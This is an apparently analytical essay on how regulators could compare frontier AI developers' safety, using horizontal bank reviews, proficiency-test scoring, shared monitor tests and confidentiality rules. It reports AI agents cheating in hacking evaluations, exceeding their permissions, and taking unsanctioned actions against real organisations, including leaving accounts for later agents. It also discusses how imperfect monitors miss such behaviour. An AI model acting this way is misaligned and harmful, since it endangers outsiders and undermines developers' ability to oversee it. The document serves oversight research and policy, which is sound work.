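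The benchmark condition limits how much frontier developers can use these exemptions. A new flagship model will usually score higher than its predecessor, so the exemptions mainly suit smaller or less capable releases. But a low benchmark score does not show that a model stays within its permissions. The code's third condition covers behaviour, but it rules out only differences the developer knows about. A non-inferiority test would require the developer to look for such differences and would set a limit on their size.

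The code does not fully prevent a gradual decline in safety. Its rules do not expressly stop a developer from taking a model that qualified by comparison with a reference model and using it as the reference for the next one. That model must have completed the code's risk assessment, but it may have done so without independent external tests. Small increases in risk that the developer disregards each time could then add up. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring every chain of comparisons to lead back to a model with a complete external assessment.

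If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. By then, the developer may already have replaced the model that relied on the reference. A shorter deadline would make sense when the reference lost its status because of a serious incident.

### A record for each release

All these comparisons depend on information that is easiest to collect at the time of release. A regulator could require developers to submit a standard record:

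| Item | Example entry | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Test version and scoring rule | Permissions test 3; cheating counts as a failure and is also reported separately | Rescoring old runs under a new rule |
| Software | Standard test software 2.1, which keeps only the model's notes | Finding results from the same conditions |
| Settings | Highest reasoning effort, three attempts per task, eight-hour limit | Repeating the test |
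| Anchor scores | The predecessor and two older models on versions 2 and 3 | Linking old and new values |
| Exposure | 200,000 agent-hours, divided by deployment | Calculating rates of real incidents |
| Known changes | New browsing tool in May; new monitor in June | Explaining a sudden rise or fall |

The EU code, by Samwald and colleagues, already requires part of this. Developers must describe how they ran and scored each evaluation, how the results compare across model versions and settings, and what has changed since their last report. The code does not specifically require anchor scores on old and new tests or a count of agent-hours. Developers must also submit at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five would be too few to rescore a test like METR's, so the regulator should also require developers to keep complete records of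 their runs.

Suppose developer E's old model exceeded its permissions in 5 percent of runs and its new model does so in 8 percent, an apparent increase of 60 percent. E also recorded a change to the test software. When E reruns the old model with the new software, the rate rises from 5 to 7.5 percent, so most of the apparent increase came from the software. After adjusting for this shift in log-odds, the new model's 8 percent corresponds to about 5.3 percent with the old software, and the regulator can add that figure to the trend. If E had deleted the old model, the regulator could not have separated the effect of the new software from that of the new model.

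## Comparing a handful of developers with one another

A record for each release lets a regulator compare a developer with its own past, but does not show why one developer contains an incident in an hour while another takes a week. Five developers are too few for percentiles or standard deviations to be useful, and a fault at a shared contractor can change all their counts at once. A regulator can instead examine every developer the same way and look for the reasons they differ.

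Bank supervisors call this a horizontal review. The same examiners give every firm the same examination at the same time.

### Horizontal reviews of large banks

The US Federal Reserve supervises the eight largest and most complex American banks through its Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC) programme. The Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institution Rating System; Regulations K and LL* (2018) describes the programme's annual horizontal reviews and its examinations of single firms.

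The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025) divides staff in the same way. Each bank is assigned a dedicated team that knows its business and handles the relationship with it. Other teams each take one subject, such as liquidity (a bank's ability to meet its payments), and examine it at several banks. A leadership group for each subject makes sure examiners apply the same criteria everywhere, and examiners who disagree about a major finding must document the disagreement and escalate it.

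The best-known horizontal exercise is the annual capital review, described in the Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institutions*. Every bank faces the same imaginary recession, with the same rise in unemployment and fall in house prices. The Federal Reserve estimates how much capital each bank would lose and uses the estimate to set that bank's capital requirement. The requirement depends on the bank's own losses, not its rank, so the method works as well with a few banks as with many.

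Examiners don't need an average to review practices either. If seven banks test a backup system every month and the eighth tests it once a year, examiners can ask the eighth for its reasons. That bank may have good reasons, such as a simpler system. Examiners use the comparison to decide what to ask, then judge the answer on its merits.

### Where the bank reviews fall short

Assessors who follow the same procedure can still reach different judgements. A&O Shearman's *US Federal Reserve Board Announces Implementation of Several Recommendations to Enhance Supervision* (2015) reports that a review of the regional Reserve Banks, which carry out much of the Federal Reserve's supervision, found inconsistent practices and documentation. The Federal Reserve also had no formal process for staff to raise differing views.

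The annual cycle can also delay the confirmation of repairs. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) looked at large banks outside the LISCC group and at foreign banks. For most of the horizontal findings it checked, supervisors took several months to confirm a bank's repairs after the bank had submitted evidence of them, mainly because staff waited for the next annual review. An AI developer could replace its leading model several times during such a wait, so a regulator should check each repair when the developer reports it.

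New criteria can also change banks' ratings when the banks themselves have not changed. According to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, changes to the Federal Reserve's framework led to more banks being rated well managed.

A shared test scenario shows only how firms would handle the risks it includes. In the early 2020s, the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios combined a recession with very low interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rates rose and its bonds lost value. The bank was not yet required to take the test, but a scenario with low rates would probably have missed its main weakness. Banks can also prepare for a scenario they expect, and AI developers could do the same.

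### A staged incident for AI developers

METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is the closest frontier AI has come to a horizontal review. METR examined all four companies over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and asked each for its most capable internal models and for information on how it monitored them.

The companies took part voluntarily, which limited what METR could compare. Until it approved the use of its private information, a company could withdraw without METR disclosing the withdrawal. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR noted this only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says it tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment.

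Letting developers withdraw without public notice can bias a comparison even if the assessor does everything well. If developer E withdrew from the running example, the average would fall from 5 unauthorised actions to 3 and the industry would look safer. A regulator with legal powers could require all five developers to take part and publish the reason for any missing result.

It could also stage an incident. Examiners could run a scripted agent at each developer that tries to copy a dummy file it has no permission to read. Senior managers would agree to the test in advance, but the monitoring staff would not be told. The examiners would record how long staff took to notice the attempt, stop it and report it. They would know exactly when the incident began, which would avoid a dispute like the one over whether OpenAI took one day or 23 to contain its agents in July.

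One staged incident per developer would prove little, because the result could depend on who was on duty. Even eight each would leave much to chance. Suppose one developer detects 6 of 8 and another detects 2 of 8. If both were equally good at detection, a gap at least that large would occur about 13 percent of the time. The examiners learn more from finding out why the second developer missed six. Its monitor may not have covered agents that start other agents, for example.

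### Scoring against a known value

Laboratories have a similar problem when only a few of them can measure a particular substance. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends every laboratory a sample of the same material and compares the results. The usual score is

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the value that the organiser has assigned to the sample, and σ is the deviation that the organiser considers acceptable for the purpose. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction calls for action.

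With many participants, the organiser can take X from their results. ISO 13528, the international standard on the statistics of these tests, gives the uncertainty of such a value as about 1.25 × s/√n, where s is a robust estimate of the participants' spread and n is their number. Under the standard, that uncertainty should be below 0.3σ. If s equals σ, five participants give an uncertainty of 0.56σ, almost twice the limit. The organiser would need at least 18 participants to meet it.

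Kuselman and Fajgelj's 2010 guide for IUPAC and CITAC, two international chemistry bodies, is about tests with fewer than 30 participants. It mainly recommends scoring laboratories against a value established independently of their results, such as that of a certified reference material. ISO 13528 gives similar advice for small groups.

The planted violations described earlier could serve as the reference material for AI monitoring. Suppose a regulator plants 50 violations in a set of agent records, gives the same set to all five developers, and accepts a deviation of 5. The table compares scores based on the true number with scores based on the group's median of 32.

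| Developer | Violations found | Score against the true value of 50 | Score against the group's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| B | 31 | −3.8 | −0.2 |
| C | 32 | −3.6 | 0 |
| D | 33 | −3.4 | 0.2 |
| E | 45 | −1.0 | 2.6 |

The median makes E look like the odd one out, although E is the only developer whose monitor works well enough. A to D miss more than a third of the violations, and the comparison with their peers hides it. (A real test would also include harmless records, so that a monitor could not score well by flagging everything.)

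The same idea can show whether developers measure their models the same way. Each developer could run the same openly available model on the same test and report its failure rate. Since they would all be testing one model, any difference beyond chance would come from the test software, the settings or the scoring. A value from an independent laboratory that had run the test many times could serve as X.

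Some quantities have no true value to score against. Nobody knows how many unauthorised actions a sound developer's agents should take in a million hours of real work, or exactly how serious an attempt to deceive a reviewer is. For these, the regulator can ask several experts to grade the same cases and publish the range of their answers. It should treat a developer's answer outside that range as a reason to ask questions, not as proof that the developer is wrong, because experts can share a mistake just as A to D do.

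### The UK institute's tests

A government laboratory that tests every developer's models under its own conditions can remove many of the differences between companies' tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it aims to show broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers. Several of its charts plot the best result so far, which can never fall, so they show how far the frontier has moved but cannot show that a developer's newest model is less safe than its previous one.

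The institute normally repeated each task ten times per model. If a model succeeds in five of ten attempts, the 95 percent interval for its true success rate on that task runs from 19 to 81 percent. Averages over many tasks are more precise, so this design is better suited to reporting trends than to comparing two models on one dangerous skill.

The institute's later work does allow a comparison. The institute measured how often models cheated in its tests of hacking skill, meaning they broke a task's rules or went outside its scope to reach the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the same rates and one count, 67 of 475 for GPT-5.4. The intervals below assume the runs were independent.

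| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 11% to 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 9% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 7% to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 6% to 11% |

The ranking of models within each company is unreliable. Even if the observed rates were exactly right, GPT-5.5 would still cheat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol about 27 percent of the time if the institute repeated the exercise. The difference between the companies is clearer. OpenAI's three models together cheated in 12.7 percent of runs and Anthropic's two in 8.4 percent, a difference of 4.3 percentage points with an interval from 1.8 to 6.8.

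An imperfect monitor could still have produced that gap. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that the monitor, another AI model, may have missed some cheating when it searched the records, so the rates are lower bounds. If it caught every attempt by GPT-5.4 but only 55 percent of those by Mythos Preview, the two models' true rates would be the same. The institute tested the monitor against cases that people had identified. To compare developers, it would need to know what share of each model's cases the monitor caught.

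### The July 2026 runs

The same institute's tests in July 2026 suggest the opposite. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks. It had deliberately allowed the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, all directed at real people and organisations. The institute found no resulting harm.

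Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. The ratio of 17 to 2 exaggerates the difference a little, because Mythos 5 had more runs. It also counts connected actions separately, and most of them came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Counting runs is better:

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one | Share of runs | 95% interval |
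|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |

The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. If the runs had been independent and the two models had the same true rate, chance would produce a gap this large about 2 percent of the time. If grouping the connected runs reduced the nine failures to four, that figure would rise to about 37 percent.

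An error by the institute may also explain part of the gap. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. The mistake would have contributed to the gap if it affected a larger share of Mythos 5's runs than of the other models' runs. It would not account for all the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

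The zero in the last row also does not show that the other five models were safer. They averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 28 percent of runs, a higher rate than the one observed for Mythos 5, would still have a one in twenty chance of no misbehavior in nine runs.

A ranking based on the cheating rates would put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, and one based on the July runs would put OpenAI ahead. Both can be correct because the comparisons share only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the July models had open internet access, and small breaches of a task's rules are a different kind of failure from sustained action against outsiders. A regulator should report the two results separately, because a single ranking would depend on the weight given to each.

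### Two companies test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

In one test, OpenAI checked whether models would invent answers to factual questions. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and gave more wrong answers. Anthropic would therefore rank ahead of OpenAI if the indicator counted wrong answers, but behind it if the indicator counted unanswered questions. Which failure matters more depends on the use, such as checking a drug dose or looking for ideas.

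Anthropic's tests found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most respects, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. The o3 finding is somewhat more credible because it went against Anthropic's interest. But each company had developed its tests mainly on its own models and knew the other's models less well, and OpenAI said the companies were not aiming for exact comparisons.

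The results also went out of date quickly. Anthropic had released Opus 4.1 three weeks before the companies published their findings on Opus 4, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by then. An exchange between two rivals can reveal blind spots in each company's tests, but it is not a horizontal review, because each company used its own tests and had a commercial interest in the result.

### Published indices

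Outside groups already grade AI companies in public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their models. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues report an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

Disclosure may have fallen less than the average score suggests, because the 2025 edition added criteria on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and it covered xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. New companies with low scores would reduce the average even if no existing company disclosed less. Measuring the real change would require comparing the same companies on the criteria that both editions share. A high score also shows only that a company is open, and what it discloses may include serious faults.

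The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on safety and converts the grades to points, with 4 for an A and 1 for a D. In its winter 2025 edition, eight experts gave these averages:

| Company | Average |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 |
| xAI | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 |
| Meta | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 |
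| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 |

The gap of 0.91 between third and fourth place is much larger than any other and probably reflects a real difference in what the panel saw. The order of the last five companies could easily change. If one of the eight experts raised Meta's overall grade by a full letter, its average would rise by 0.125, moving it from sixth place to fourth.

This index had also changed since its summer edition, growing from 33 indicators to 35 and from seven companies to eight. Z.ai's score rose from 0.62 to 1.12 over the same period. Part of that rise could come from the new indicators or fuller evidence, so the score alone does not show that the company became safer.

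### Reporting differences instead of ranks

The running example shows that a rank based on incident counts can mean little. If B had reported 5 unauthorised actions instead of 3, it would have dropped from joint second to fourth. Even if D's true rate were 4 a quarter and A's only 2, A would by chance report more than D in 15 percent of quarters and the same number in another 12 percent.

Ranks also hide differences in the developers' mix of work and in their monitoring. The regulator should therefore report how far each developer's rate is from an independently chosen value, how uncertain that difference is, and what might explain it. The next table uses the panel's estimate of 3 events per million agent-hours as that value, and the explanations in it are invented.

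| Developer | Events per million agent-hours | Difference from 3 | 95% interval for the difference | What may explain the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −2.8 to 4.2 | Monitor finds 40% of planted violations |
| B | 3 | 0 | −2.4 to 5.8 | Monitor finds 90% |
| C | 3 | 0 | −2.4 to 5.8 | Monitor finds 90% |
| D | 4 | 1 | −1.9 to 7.2 | Monitor finds 90%; more security testing than the others |
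| E | 13 | 10 | 3.9 to 19.2 | Monitor finds 90%; nine events from one new model |

Only E's interval excludes zero, so only E's count warrants a response. Dividing each count by the share of planted violations found gives estimates of 5.0 for A, 3.3 for B and C, 4.4 for D and 14.4 for E, which moves A from best to second worst. A's real problem is weak monitoring, which would have improved its rank in a league table of raw counts.

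The regulator cannot stop journalists from using such a table to rank developers, but it can list developers alphabetically, put the interval next to every figure, and base no penalty or reward on a developer's rank.

### Confidentiality with few firms

Developers may ask the regulator to publish only industry totals. With two firms, a total doesn't hide either firm's count from the other. If D and E were the only developers and the regulator published a total of 17 events, D could subtract its own 4 and learn that E had 13.

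Publishing only a combined total for five firms gives each firm's count some protection, but not much. When the regulator publishes a total of 25, D can subtract its own 4 and learn that the other firms had 21 between them. If A, B and C had disclosed their counts, D could work out E's exactly. Companies do disclose incidents voluntarily, as Anthropic did in July 2026. Breaking the total down by type of work makes it easier to tell which firm a count belongs to, since some types may involve only one or two developers.

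Statistical agencies often suppress a total when one firm contributes too much of it. If the regulator withheld any total in which one firm had more than half the events, it would withhold this one, because E had 13 of 25. The public would lose the figure in the quarter when one developer was doing badly, and readers could infer from the gap in the series that one developer dominated the count.

California will soon face this problem. Under SB 53, frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised, aggregated information about them every year from 2027. The published information excludes trade secrets and details that could harm security. The law also defines incidents narrowly, so the yearly totals could be very small. For example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a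 separate category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls.

Leaving out a developer's name will not hide its identity if the incident is famous. Readers would recognize OpenAI from a summary that mentioned several hundred agents breaking into a company that hosts AI models. Lawsuits can also reveal how many incidents a developer has had. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the state's industry total used a similar definition, anyone could subtract 80 to get the count for all other developers.

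Competition law is a further constraint, because rivals that exchange detailed business data may use it to limit competition. US guidance for health care once set out a safe harbour for surveys of prices and costs if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined data from at least five firms, with no firm contributing more than 25 percent. The antitrust agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, partly because they considered it outdated, but it is still a useful yardstick. Five AI developers would just meet the minimum number, but E's 52 percent of the events would exceed the 25 percent limit.

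Reporting incident counts to a regulator should carry less legal risk than exchanging prices with rivals. Agent-hours are more sensitive, because quarterly figures for each product would show competitors how fast one another's sales were growing. The regulator could collect the hours itself and publish only rates and intervals. It would have to round them, because a rival could work out the hours from the exact rate and the number of events.

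With only five firms, anonymous counts of serious incidents would not really be anonymous, so publishing each developer's count by name is more honest. The NRC publishes indicator values for named reactors. The main drawback is that naming developers gives them a reason to look less hard for incidents. The regulator can weaken this incentive by publishing, alongside each count, the share of planted violations that each monitor detected, and by penalising late or missing reports more heavily than high counts.

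### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

A horizontal review needs people inside each company who can access its records. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

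Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations:

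| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
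| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its review will cover how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

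Critics argue that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

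Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilots do not amount to employee-level access. He quotes a condition in Apollo Research's agreement that bars the team from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team may say so. Two developers with the same fault could therefore look different because one confirmed it and the other did not.

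The companies also negotiated over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve full reports but removes confidential information.

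So far these arrangements are closer to examinations of single firms than to a horizontal review. The assessors at OpenAI are each studying something different, so nobody can compare a finding about OpenAI's training runs with an equivalent finding from Google or Meta. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is the best placed to compare those two, if both agree to the same questions and dates.

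According to Reuters, the parties discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. Under such a rule, a single team would have to visit the companies one after another. Five visits of four weeks each would take 20 weeks. The industry's leading model has recently changed about every seven weeks, so at that pace it would change about three times over that period.

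Separate teams could work at the same time if they asked the same questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims and report the result publicly. If each developer writes its own claims, the company with the most cautious claims faces the easiest test. A regulator could instead write a few claims for all developers, such as "no agent exceeded its permissions during internal use in March without the monitor detecting it".

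The teams would also have to apply the same standard. Before the review, the regulator could have every team grade the same 50 invented incident records and compare the results with correct grades it had set in advance. It could then retrain any team that graded too leniently, before that team's findings affected any developer's result.
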